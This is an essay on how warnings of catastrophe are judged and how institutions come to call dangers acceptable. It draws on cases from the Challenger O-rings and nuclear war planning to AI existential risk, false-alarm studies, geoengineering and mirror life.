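Everyone in this dispute has an interest. MIRI and AlgorithmWatch both need funds for their work, and Andreessen invests in technology companies. As with the committees that judged chemicals, an interest makes a warning weaker evidence, but the warning is worthless only if the people who gave it would have given it whatever they found. The same is true of promises, such as the claim that AI will cure diseases.

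### Big bang, low bar

The philosopher Huw Price answers both Fuller's kind of objection and attacks on the motives of people who warn of catastrophe. His *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. According to the editorial, the idea of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them. Price had an interest too, as a former academic director of a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, but readers can check his argument without taking his word for it.

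His principle is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Suppose that monitoring a technology costs $10 million and would reliably prevent a disaster. On average, monitoring is worth the money if the chance of the disaster is greater than the cost of monitoring divided by the damage. That threshold is 1 in 100 for a disaster that would cost $1 billion and 1 in 100,000 for one that would cost $1 trillion.

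Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Thiokol, which made parts of the booster rockets, warned months before the January 1986 launch that the rubber seals could fail. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, they argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers at first agreed. NASA officials objected, and one asked whether he was supposed to wait until April. The managers then overruled their engineers. The seals failed and all seven astronauts died. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of such a failure, but the physicist Richard Feynman later consulted engineers who put it at about 1 in 100.

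The case shows how people who dislike a warning can turn against those who give it. Price acknowledges that the case differs from AI. Boisjoly's team had designed the part they were worried about, and NASA had procedures for hearing them, though these failed. Price also chose a warning that proved correct. A fair test of how much to trust such warnings would include launches that went well despite engineers' objections.

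For AI, Price suggests commercial aviation as a very rough guide, with about one serious accident in ten million flights. He would treat that as an upper limit on acceptable risk for a technology that threatens the whole species. The comparison does not define the equivalent of a flight, so the one in ten million risk could apply to each new model, each year or the whole future of AI. Whatever the figure, he concludes that people who want to dismiss a danger to everyone need much stronger evidence than people who want to investigate it, because wrongly dismissing it could do far more harm than wrongly investigating it.

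The principle supports monitoring more readily than prohibition. If abandoning the technology in the example cost $100 billion, doing so to prevent the $1 trillion disaster would be worthwhile only if the chance of disaster were above 1 in 10. But imaginative people could probably list 10,000 possible disasters, and monitoring all of them at $10 million each would also cost $100 billion. Governments would have to choose which ones to monitor, so Jasanoff's question about pathways matters even to someone who accepts Price's rule.

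### Does one fear crowd out another?

People suspected that stories about superintelligence distract from present problems well before anyone measured the effect. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* reports this opinion from interviews with experts. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into steps and questions each. For example, the success of ChatGPT could explain both the talk of extinction and the surge of investment in AI, so the talk may not have caused the surge. Even if it did attract investment, that alone would not make anyone neglect present harms.

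Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested whether warnings of existential risk from AI distract individuals from its immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, most in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks from AI. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of one newspaper, so that differences in style would not affect the results.

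Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which participants thought AI more likely to cause. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms rose slightly. In the second, participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. This drop did not appear in the third and largest experiment.

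This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias. However, participants saw only a few headlines, and they rated each risk separately, so they could worry about both without having to choose between them, as a ministry with a fixed budget must. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

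Whether warnings of catastrophe take money from work on present harms depends on whether they increase total spending. Suppose a country spends $100 million a year on AI risks, with $10 million for possible catastrophes and $90 million for present harms. After a wave of warnings, it raises spending on catastrophes to $40 million. If the total stays at $100 million, funding for present harms falls to $60 million. If the warnings raise the total to $150 million, funding for present harms rises to $110 million, although its share falls from 90% to about 73%. The $336 million that Müller and Spielkamp cite is consistent with either case, because it does not show what the donors would otherwise have funded.

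Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction from AI in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. The European Union adopted its AI Act the next year, but Oldenburg and Papyshev describe the act as focused on present harms. In the United States, President Trump's 2025 order on AI made American leadership the priority and treated regulation as an obstacle. That fits Jasanoff's remark that promise drowns out fear, and suggests that people campaigning against present harms and people campaigning against extinction may lose more to enthusiasm for AI than to each other.

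Specialists have not all focused on one danger either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey, asked 272 experts to choose from 24 types of AI risk the three that worried them most over the five years to 2030. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common answer, followed by the concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%. The survey records what experts worry about, not where their funding goes.

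Some work would reduce both kinds of harm. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing AI could make other existential risks worse. Müller and Spielkamp describe one path in which human rights violations weaken democracy, governments become less able to cooperate, and societies can no longer deal with a threat to their existence. Price, too, wants the same institutions to handle short-term and long-term risks, because decisions made now may limit what people can do later. But research on controlling a superhuman system does little for someone denied a loan by a biased program, so governments would still have to decide how much to spend on each kind of harm.

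## When have social studies found a danger understated?

Scholars can use the methods they apply to warnings to examine how an institution came to call something safe. Some of the best-known studies of this kind concluded that the danger was greater than the experts believed.

### How O-ring damage became normal

Price used the *Challenger* disaster to show how managers can turn against engineers who bring bad news. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan looked at the years before the disaster, when managers and engineers repeatedly agreed to fly with seals they knew could burn.

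Each joint between the segments of a space shuttle booster rocket had two rubber O-rings to keep hot gas in, with the second as a backup. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), neither NASA nor Thiokol expected the gas to touch the rings. But in a 1977 test, the metal parts of the joint bent apart under pressure instead of closing, which loosened the rings. Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol did not think the movement would cause significant problems, and NASA kept the design.

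On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into an O-ring. Two more O-rings eroded in February 1984. Thiokol then calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. Although nobody had expected this damage, NASA decided that some erosion was acceptable within an official limit, with a margin of 0.005 inches.

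The commission's flight records show damage or signs of heat on the rings after two of the first nine flights and 12 of the next 15. Another of the first nine flights lost its boosters at sea. Meanwhile, NASA had raised the air pressure it used to check the joints for leaks. The higher-pressure test probably added to the damage by blowing holes in the protective putty, which let gas reach the rings.

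Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance. In *System Effects*, a later chapter comparing *Challenger* with the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, she describes how the evidence misled people. After a flight with damage, the next often had less, which suggested that the latest repair had worked. Some damage was so unusual that engineers thought it unlikely to happen again, and other damage became so common that it looked normal. Because engineers judged each case against the limit they had accepted before, the limit could move a long way without anyone choosing to take a large risk.

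NASA's organisation made the drift harder to stop. The agency needed to keep to its schedule to secure funding from Congress. It halted flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not for an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Senior officials and safety staff also depended on the project engineers for their analysis, so each level of review tended to confirm the level below. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy because the structure hid the danger without anyone concealing it.

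The Presidential Commission instead found that the people who approved the launch did not know the recent history of the O-rings or Thiokol's original advice against launching below 53°F, and that they would probably have waited if they had known. Vaughan says everyone at the agency knew about the O-ring problem. Each account may be partly right, because an official could have known that rings sometimes eroded without knowing about the engineers' objections that night. But the better reporting the commission wanted would have helped little if the reports still described the damage as acceptable.

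The loss of *Columbia* supports Vaughan on this point. Foam from the fuel tank had struck shuttles on many flights, and NASA had come to accept it before a piece fatally damaged *Columbia*'s wing. NASA had replaced managers and changed its reporting rules after the *Challenger* accident in 1986, but the official investigators found the same organisational pattern. Vaughan worked on their staff, however, so their report is not fully independent confirmation of her theory.

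The temperature records show how easily engineers could miss a danger in their own data. The commission's findings, printed in the Los Angeles Times (1986), compared the 24 earlier launches. Only four of the 21 launches at 61°F or warmer had shown heat damage to the joints between booster segments, but all three colder launches had. *Challenger*'s joints were at about 31°F. The seven launches with damage ranged from 53°F to 75°F, so someone who looked at those alone, without the undamaged flights, would have seen little connection with cold.

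### The fires missing from the war plans

A nuclear explosion flattens buildings and starts fires over a wide area. The fires can merge into one mass fire, whose rising hot air draws in violent winds. Lynn Eden, in *Whole World on Fire* (2004), reports that with modern weapons this fire often does much more damage than the blast, and does so predictably. Yet for over half a century American planners counted only blast when they calculated what a warhead would destroy. Her analysis implies that the true damage could be two to five times what they predicted.

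Eden used declassified documents and interviews to find out why. Before the Second World War, American air force doctrine favoured precision bombing, in which crews aimed explosives at particular targets such as factories, so analysts learned to predict how structures respond to blast. After the war they applied this expertise to nuclear weapons, even though fire had destroyed much of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They had the data, staff and methods to improve their blast predictions, which research on fire lacked, and each improvement made blast the natural subject for the next study.

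Eden calls the military's approach an organisational frame. A frame, in the definition Hughes quotes in a review, determines what an organisation counts as a problem, how it represents the problem, and which solutions it will consider. Excellent scientists working within the blast frame could still leave out most of the destruction.

Fire was also harder to predict, because it depends on the weather and on what there is to burn. *Whole World on Fire* describes how this uncertainty, along with resistance within the military, slowed attempts to model it. But planners who leave out an uncertain quantity are in effect setting it to zero. Suppose a warhead's blast would destroy four square miles, and blast and fire together would destroy between eight and 20. A planner who reports four because nobody can agree on the larger figure is reporting a number that everybody knows is too low.

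This error led the government to build more weapons. If blast calculations call for two warheads on each of 100 targets, but one would be enough once fire is included, the plan requires 200 warheads instead of 100. Because planners underestimated the damage each weapon would do, they ended up with an arsenal that could do far more harm than they intended. Public warnings about nuclear war based on their figures would also have understated the danger.

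A specialist in nuclear effects wrote a hostile review of *Whole World on Fire* in Physics Today. The reviewer thought Eden had mistaken facts long familiar in the field for a discovery, and accused her of assuming a conspiracy to hide them. But Eden attributes the omission of fire damage from war plans to routine and expertise, not conspiracy. If specialists already knew about fire damage, her question of why planners left it out becomes more pressing. They nearly included it in the early 1990s.

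A comparison with other countries would test Eden's explanation better. If Soviet planners with a different bombing doctrine also ignored fire, the difficulty of predicting fire damage would be a more likely cause than American doctrine. In *Response to My Critics*, Eden says that she asked a few retired Russian generals but got no clear answer, and that she did not search the British archives.

### Three billion hours without a failure

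NASA took confidence from the 24 successful shuttle flights before the *Challenger* disaster. But if the true risk was 1 in 100 per launch, as engineers told Feynman, the chance of 24 successes in a row was 0.99²⁴, or about 79%. Even at a risk of 1 in 25, it was 38%. The flights were therefore almost no evidence that the risk was as low as 1 in 100,000.

In *Rational Accidents* (2024), John Downer, an STS scholar at the University of Bristol, examines this problem in machines that must almost never fail. His main case is the jetliner, whose critical systems appear to average more than a billion hours between catastrophic failures.

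The time needed to demonstrate this by testing follows from a short calculation. If failures happen at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, a test has to be long enough that a system with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT ≈ 3

For a rate of one failure in a billion hours, T is about three billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 units running day and night accumulates about 8.8 million hours a year, so the test would take about 340 years. If one unit failed during the test, it would need about 4.7 billion hours, or 540 years. A single year of testing without a failure would show only that the rate was below about one in 2.9 million hours. Likewise, 100 of the invented laboratories would need 300 years without an escape to confirm a rate of 1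 in 10,000 a year.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion of self-driving cars, points out that the calculation also assumes the machine and the way people use it stay the same. A major software update could make much of the earlier evidence irrelevant.

Engineers have to rely partly on calculation, and they often get very low figures by adding backups. If each of three computers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a flight, and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. But if they share a software fault that disables all of them on one flight in a million, the true risk is about a thousand times higher than the calculated risk. Downer (2009) argues in *When Failure is an Option* that this reliance on backups shapes how regulators judge all complex systems. The space shuttle's O-rings had a similar weakness, because the bending that put the first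 ring under strain could also loosen the second.

Tests and models never reproduce the world exactly. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer explains that each tenfold improvement in reliability requires engineers to foresee events ten times rarer. Eventually, something they have misunderstood is likely to matter more than anything they have calculated. Suppose an analysis gives a rate of one failure per billion hours, but there is a 1% chance that it has missed a fault that raises the rate to one per million hours. The expected rate is then about 11 failures per billion hours, and over 90% of it comes from the possible missed fault.

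Airlines gained their safety record by learning from accidents. In a *Book Review*, Downer notes that there were 51 fatal commercial crashes in 1929, and that the same rate per mile today would mean over 7,000 a year. Investigators studied crashes and near misses for decades, and manufacturers had to accept findings that they were at fault. Manufacturers also kept their designs stable, delaying or giving up promising new materials and layouts, so that experience with one aircraft applied to the next. A fleet of 20,000 jetliners, each flying eight hours a day, would need about 51 years to accumulate three billion hours, which is too long to wait before trusting a new model. Passengers can trust it sooner because it closely resembles aircraft with long flight records.

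That trust depends on manufacturers keeping up these habits. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, apparently because someone had left out bolts. Downer saw this as a sign of a wider decline at Boeing, though he warned against drawing large conclusions from one case.

A technology whose first serious failure would be a catastrophe cannot earn trust in this way. Its builders cannot learn from dozens of disasters, and there may be too few units to build up experience. Four hundred nuclear reactors, for instance, would need about 850 years to run for three billion hours. Their designs also differ, so one reactor's record is less useful for judging another.

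Operators can still learn from smaller faults and near misses if a catastrophe would develop through faults they can see beforehand. A machine may also be safe even though nobody can prove it. Downer's argument shows that a claim of one failure in a billion hours deserves much less confidence than its precision suggests, but it does not show that the true rate is high.

### How often do warnings prove false?

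The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collected 14 cases in which people had warned of a hazard. They included radiation, which was reported to have caused injuries by 1896, and asbestos, which was the subject of a credible warning by 1898. The editors asked each author when the first credible warning came and what regulators did about it. Experts sometimes raise false alarms too, but all 14 of these hazards turned out to be real, and governments had treated them as harmless for too long.

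The agency suggested that one reason for such delays is that the costs of prevention usually come soon and fall on identifiable people, while the costs of doing nothing are more scattered and appear later. However, most of the authors had been closely involved in the cases they described. The editors looked for false alarms and invited industry to suggest some, but found none they considered suitable. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* lists the Y2K computer bug as a possible case for later study.

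For the agency's second volume, Hansen and Tickner took up that search in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They reviewed published literature and websites, interviewed experts from universities, industry and campaign groups, and found 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm. Most came from a few books by critics of regulation. Hansen and Tickner accepted a case as a false alarm only if a government had regulated the activity and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk did not exist.

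| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Nobody regulated the activity | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk would have created another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | The 1976 swine flu |

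The other three false alarms concerned saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is no reason to avoid precaution.

That conclusion is stronger than their count allows. Of the 32 cases with a clear verdict of "real" or "false alarm", four (12.5%) were false alarms. But a full count of false warnings would also include the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, which large studies have refuted. If all 11 unregulated alarms and all 32 uncertain ones were false, the share would rise to 47 out of 75, or 63%. The real figure for these cases probably lies well inside that range, but it can't be determined from the review.

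Some of the verdicts are also doubtful. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) criticised an earlier version of the study for classing risks as real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For instance, that version treated an assumption that children swallowed contaminated soil as evidence that the risk from dioxin was real. The list also counts the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although food regulators generally consider it safe. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

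The swine flu case comes closest to a warning of catastrophe. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The strain resembled the virus that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole American population, at a planned cost of $135 million. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme because of a possible link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths. The flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter, so the vaccine cannot have prevented a pandemic, and the warning was not self-defeating.

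The alarm was false, but acting on it may still have been reasonable. The programme cost roughly $225 million, including lawsuits and other expenses. The 1968 pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion. Leaving aside the deaths from side effects, a programme that could prevent such a loss was worth the money by Price's rule if the chance of a pandemic was above about 6%. Every new strain scientists had seen until then had led to a major epidemic. But officials could have handled the decision better. One member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the minutes record no real discussion of the idea. Some colleagues thought distribution would then take too long.

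These records are only a rough guide to a catastrophe without precedent. A toxicologist who worries about a new solvent can test it on animals and compare it with older solvents. Even so, 32 of the 88 cases remained unresolved, and nearly every warning of human extinction would be unresolved too. Hansen and Tickner found that false alarms mostly cost money, and less of it when people had alternatives, such as other sweeteners in place of saccharin. Giving up a whole technology over a false alarm could cost far more. The reasons for delay apply better to such a catastrophe than the percentages do, because the burden of preventing a global disaster would also come early and fall on people able to object.

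### Studies that start from a failure

A critic could object that these scholars found understated dangers because they went looking for them. Vaughan began with an accident, Eden with an error, and the European Environment Agency with hazards that almost everyone now recognizes.

The objection matters most for claims about causes. Suppose engineers come to accept repeated damage in 200 of 1,000 projects, and four of those 200 end in disaster. If one of the other 800 ends in disaster, the risk is 16 times as high in the projects where engineers accepted damage. If 16 of the 800 do, the risk is 2% in both groups and accepting damage makes no difference. A scholar who studied only the four disasters among the 200 would write the same four histories in either case.

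Vaughan recognises part of this problem, warning that hindsight after *Columbia* draws attention to everything that went wrong and hides the mistakes that NASA's earlier reforms may have prevented. The fuel duct gives her some comparison within NASA, since it shows that the agency could stop for a danger it recognised. The objection applies less to Hansen and Tickner, who started from alarms that critics thought were false, and barely applies to Downer, who studied a success and whose calculation does not depend on any case. Together these studies establish that experts can understate a danger for years in good faith, and explain how, but they do not establish that experts usually do.

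To find out how often accepted problems turn out to be dangerous, researchers would need a list that also includes the harmless ones. NASA began to assemble something like this after *Columbia*. It set up an engineering and safety centre to review the recurring faults that engineers had judged no threat to flight since the start of the shuttle programme, and to check whether those judgements were right.

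## How can public participation be combined with caution about catastrophe?

People who fear a catastrophe may want to leave decisions to the few who understand the danger, while supporters of participation may distrust those few. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) try to avoid this choice. They think human extinction deserves serious study, but that the field studying it relies too heavily on the values of a small group. They were criticising their own field, since when they wrote the first version in 2021, Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

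### The case against "techno-utopian" risk studies

Cremer and Kemp call the field's original approach techno-utopian. Its supporters believe that advanced technology could create vast numbers of very happy beings, many of them no longer human, and that people today have an overwhelming duty to keep that future possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose papers helped found the field, counts a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. His definition covers a nuclear war that killed everyone, but also a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress.

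Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would put these two futures in the same category. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories behind this approach. They also cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% of whom were men. Neither survey measured what the wider public thinks, and Cremer and Kemp ask for more research on that.

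Cremer and Kemp accept that an unusual view may be correct, but they object that it can influence advice to governments while looking like neutral analysis. In *The Precipice*, for example, the philosopher Toby Ord names AI as the largest source of existential risk over the next century. He recommends research on making advanced AI safe, and Cremer and Kemp ask why he does not recommend delaying or stopping its development. Someone who saw no need to reach technological maturity might well prefer delay.

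Cremer and Kemp think technological determinism also explains this preference. Bostrom has conjectured that people will eventually acquire every important basic capability unless technological development effectively stops. Researchers who believe this have little reason to consider bans, so they try to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp answer that states have given up technologies such as weather weapons. States' record of restraint supports them, except for weapons that every major power thought decisive.

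Cremer and Kemp's most serious charge concerns response risk, the danger that measures against a catastrophe will themselves do great harm. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom asked how to protect civilisation if a new invention let small groups destroy it. One answer was for everyone to wear a tag with cameras and microphones, monitored by officials who could send in the police. He meant this for an extreme case, but Cremer and Kemp fear that a government could use such ideas to justify surveillance long before anyone had shown it to be necessary.

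Fear of catastrophe has concentrated power before. The United States let the president alone order a nuclear attack because it feared a sudden war. A study of natural disasters also found that more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. This does not prove that the powers caused the deaths, since badly prepared governments may be more likely to use them.

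Judging the risks of a response to a catastrophic threat involves values as well as forecasts. Suppose, using invented figures, that mass surveillance would cut the chance of extinction this century from 2% to 1%, but would have a 5% chance of producing a permanent dictatorship. On average, it would do more good than harm only if the dictatorship were less than a fifth as bad as extinction. Analysts may be able to estimate the percentages, but they have no special authority to decide for everyone else how bad one outcome is compared with the other.

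### Their remedies, and the replies

Cremer and Kemp propose studying the causes of catastrophe and extinction separately from the ethical questions of what would make extinction bad and what kinds of society are worth having. A biologist could then estimate the danger of a virus without first deciding whether humans should colonise space. They want researchers to state their assumptions and to borrow methods from disaster research, which considers people's exposure and vulnerability as well as the hazard. They also want citizens' assemblies to deliberate on the field's policy recommendations, and ordinary citizens to approve them. *Reply to Ruhl and Craig* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) similarly calls for legitimate and democratic governance of extreme climate risks.

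Some early readers replied that no single techno-utopian approach existed, or that it did not dominate the field. Cremer and Kemp describe it as an ideal type, a simplified model that individual thinkers match to different degrees. This is a fair way to describe a tradition, but a criticism of Bostrom may not apply to Ord as a result. Cremer also reported that some senior scholars had tried to stop publication for fear of offending donors, though she did not know whether the fear was justified. William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, responded by offering to help fund detailed criticism of the movement's ideas.

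Their claim that democracy would produce better judgements is open to more doubt. It rests partly on Lu Hong and Scott Page's theorem that a varied group of problem solvers can outperform a group of the individually best ones, because the best tend to get stuck in the same places. The theorem assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a better solution and has some skill at finding one. It therefore supports adding ecologists and farm vets to a panel of virologists. It has little bearing on disputes over values, and it does not imply that a random crowd would understand a virus better than virologists do.

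Other researchers have proposed ways to involve more people. Lalitha Sundaram, who works on biosecurity in Cambridge, has argued that governing dangerous science depends partly on the habits and norms of scientists themselves. The linguist Sheri Wells-Jensen, who has written with SJ Beard about inclusion, gives the example of a blind astronaut, for whom smoke or a lighting failure would be less of a handicap because they would be used to working without sight. People whom planners usually leave out may know how to cope with conditions the planners have never experienced.

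### Dividing the work

Involving both specialists and the public requires deciding who answers which questions. In *Understanding Risk* (1996), the US National Research Council proposed a method it called an analytic-deliberative process. Analysis means answering factual questions with methods that other experts can check. In deliberation, people discuss what matters to them and what to do. American agencies had often treated the description of a risk as a summary that scientists wrote for officials at the end of an assessment, but the council wanted the work to start from the decision people faced.

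Public participation can alternate with expert analysis of the risks. Suppose a city plans a waste incinerator. Residents say that many of them eat fish from the river, so toxicologists add fish to their study. They find that most of the exposure would come from fish caught near one outflow pipe. The residents then ask what it would cost to move the pipe, and engineers work out an answer. If the toxicologists had worked alone until the end, they might have studied only the air and missed the exposure from fish.

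Stirling's account of precaution helps to decide how much public participation a case needs. He regards precaution as a process for learning more before making a commitment. Critics often treat it instead as a rule against anything that might cause serious harm, and object that such a rule would sometimes forbid inaction as well. In Stirling's 2007 scheme, officials first screen each technology. If the threat is serious and well established, they restrict the technology at once. If the threat is serious but uncertain, they order a wider appraisal that includes alternatives, claimed benefits and the chance of reversing the effects. They turn to public deliberation when people disagree mainly about values, and use ordinary risk assessment for everything else, such as a new design of ladder.

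Together, the two approaches suggest the following division.

| Question | Who should answer it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Can the harm happen, and by what steps? | Specialists | The answer does not depend on what people want |
| Will people use the technology as the analysts assume? | Specialists, with operators and neighbours | People on the spot know what happens in practice |
| Which harms and alternatives should analysts study? | Both | The choice depends on values and on what is technically possible |
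| How much risk is acceptable, and for what benefit? | The public, through elected bodies and citizens' panels | They bear the risk |
| What evidence would be enough to go ahead? | Both | Specialists know what a test can show, and the public can say how sure it wants to be |

Co-production implies that these divisions will never be entirely clean. A toxicologist who decides how strong the evidence must be before calling a chemical harmful is also deciding whether a false alarm is worse than a missed danger. Cremer and Kemp accept that risk analysis will always contain some value judgments. The remedy is to have experts report more than once, so that people can send a question back when they find a value judgment hidden in the answer.

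### The balloon that never flew

The Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) shows what can happen when deliberation starts late. Harvard scientists, including Frank Keutsch and David Keith, planned to send a balloon about 20 kilometres up, release at most about two kilograms of mineral dust, and use instruments on the balloon to measure how the particles behaved. This was far too little dust to affect the climate. Supporters wanted better data because reflecting sunlight might one day prevent some of the worst effects of warming.

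Harvard already had an advisory committee when the team planned a first flight from northern Sweden for June 2021. The flight would test the equipment without releasing any dust. In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, and Swedish environmental groups asked for the flight to be cancelled. They objected that nobody had consulted the Saami. They also warned that the technology could have catastrophic effects and weaken efforts to cut emissions. The committee advised the team to engage with the public in Sweden before flying, and the flight did not go ahead. Harvard ended the project in March 2024.

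Both sides feared catastrophe. Supporters feared extreme warming, while the Saami Council feared, among other things, what would happen if people began cooling the planet and then suddenly stopped. Cremer and Kemp describe the same danger. If a war or a large volcanic eruption disabled the cooling system for a long time, the warming it had masked would occur very quickly.

Climate scientists can estimate how fast that warming would be. Whether the prospect of cooling would make governments cut emissions more slowly is a question for social scientists and people who know how governments behave. Neither group can determine whether the Saami were entitled to a say before the flight. The advisory committee's answer was reasonable, because talking to people in Sweden first would have been a small burden on the team.

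Ending the research may not have made anyone safer. The measurements might have supported the technology or revealed a flaw that would discourage a government from using it in a crisis. People in countries threatened by extreme heat also had a stake in the result, but choosing a launch site in Sweden gave them no part in the discussion. An agreement at the start on who should take part and what would allow the flight to proceed could have protected the Saami's right to object without making every objection a permanent veto.

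### Mirror life

Scientists warned about mirror life before the technology to create it existed. Many biological molecules can take two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, but the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants in 2019, totalling nearly $4 million, for work towards mirror cells (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

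In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror life in *Science*, supported by a 299-page technical report. Chemistry World's *Pause work on 'mirror life', recommends panel of international experts* summarises their reasoning. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to respond properly to a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They saw few benefits, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules in other ways. They concluded that nobody should create mirror life unless "compelling evidence" emerged that it would be safe.

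Some of the 38 had previously hoped to create such organisms, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, an October 2026 article from the National University of Singapore. Their change of mind makes the warning more credible because they gave up a goal of their own, but it does not settle the biological questions. Ting Zhu, who builds mirror-image molecular systems at Westlake University in China, supported caution but told Chemistry World that he did not expect anyone to synthesise a complete mirror bacterium in the foreseeable future.

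The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) reports a workshop held in Washington in September 2025, where experts disagreed about much of the danger. They did not know how quickly an immune system would respond to mirror cells, whether such cells could find enough food, or whether some predators could eat them. One speaker warned about cells that live on molecules without handedness, because these cells would not need mirror-image food. Another thought that natural barriers might prevent scientists from ever creating a self-replicating mirror organism. A fund whose advisory committee members all helped write the original warning requested the workshop, but the proceedings include many doubts about that warning.

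Official bodies have since moved quickly. In March 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Mirror Life* described the risks of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high" and called for a global forum to define red lines. UNESCO's bioethics committee supported a precautionary moratorium. On 20 July, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibited federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Agencies have 180 days to issue detailed guidance. The policy does not ban private work; such a ban would need further legislation. It also generally allows research done entirely on computers. Scientists and policymakers met again in Singapore on 28 and 29 September, but no binding global ban exists.

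Most people in the debate want to protect research on mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. The UK Government's *Mirror life*, a note on an expert meeting in January 2025, uses the distinction between mirror molecules and mirror organisms as the starting point for regulation. The Straits Times reports that more than 20 approved medicines already contain at least one right-handed amino acid.

Agreeing on where research should stop is harder. One candidate is the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes make a cell's proteins, and a mirror version could make mirror proteins, perhaps including parts for more mirror ribosomes. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that some scientists already treat it as a line nobody should cross. At the National Academies workshop, the biochemist Andrew Ellington explained that it might be one because putting a self-copying set of mirror components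 inside a membrane might give researchers a route to a mirror cell. Other participants thought large technical obstacles would remain even then.

A red line at the ribosome would not affect today's medicines, which chemists made without one, but it could prevent cheaper production of future drugs. In GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a panel held by a Geneva science foundation, Gérard Escher argues for clear, narrow red lines rather than sweeping global frameworks. The Singapore proposal would increase scrutiny in stages as laboratories combined more of the necessary capabilities. Specialists can judge how much closer each stage brings researchers to making a living cell. People outside the laboratory should help decide which medical benefits are worth the added risk, but so far the meetings have mostly involved scientists, officials and funders.

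### Secrecy, speed and people without a vote

Public deliberation about mirror life could spread information that helps someone build it. But citizens do not need laboratory instructions to judge whether the research has a good purpose or who should oversee it. The U.S. Government policy encourages research institutions to include local people on the bodies that review risky experiments, and suggests non-disclosure agreements to protect sensitive information. Local members who sign these agreements could ask difficult questions but might not be able to share the answers with their community. The policy also requires a national review body to report publicly each year on its recommendations, leaving out sensitive details.

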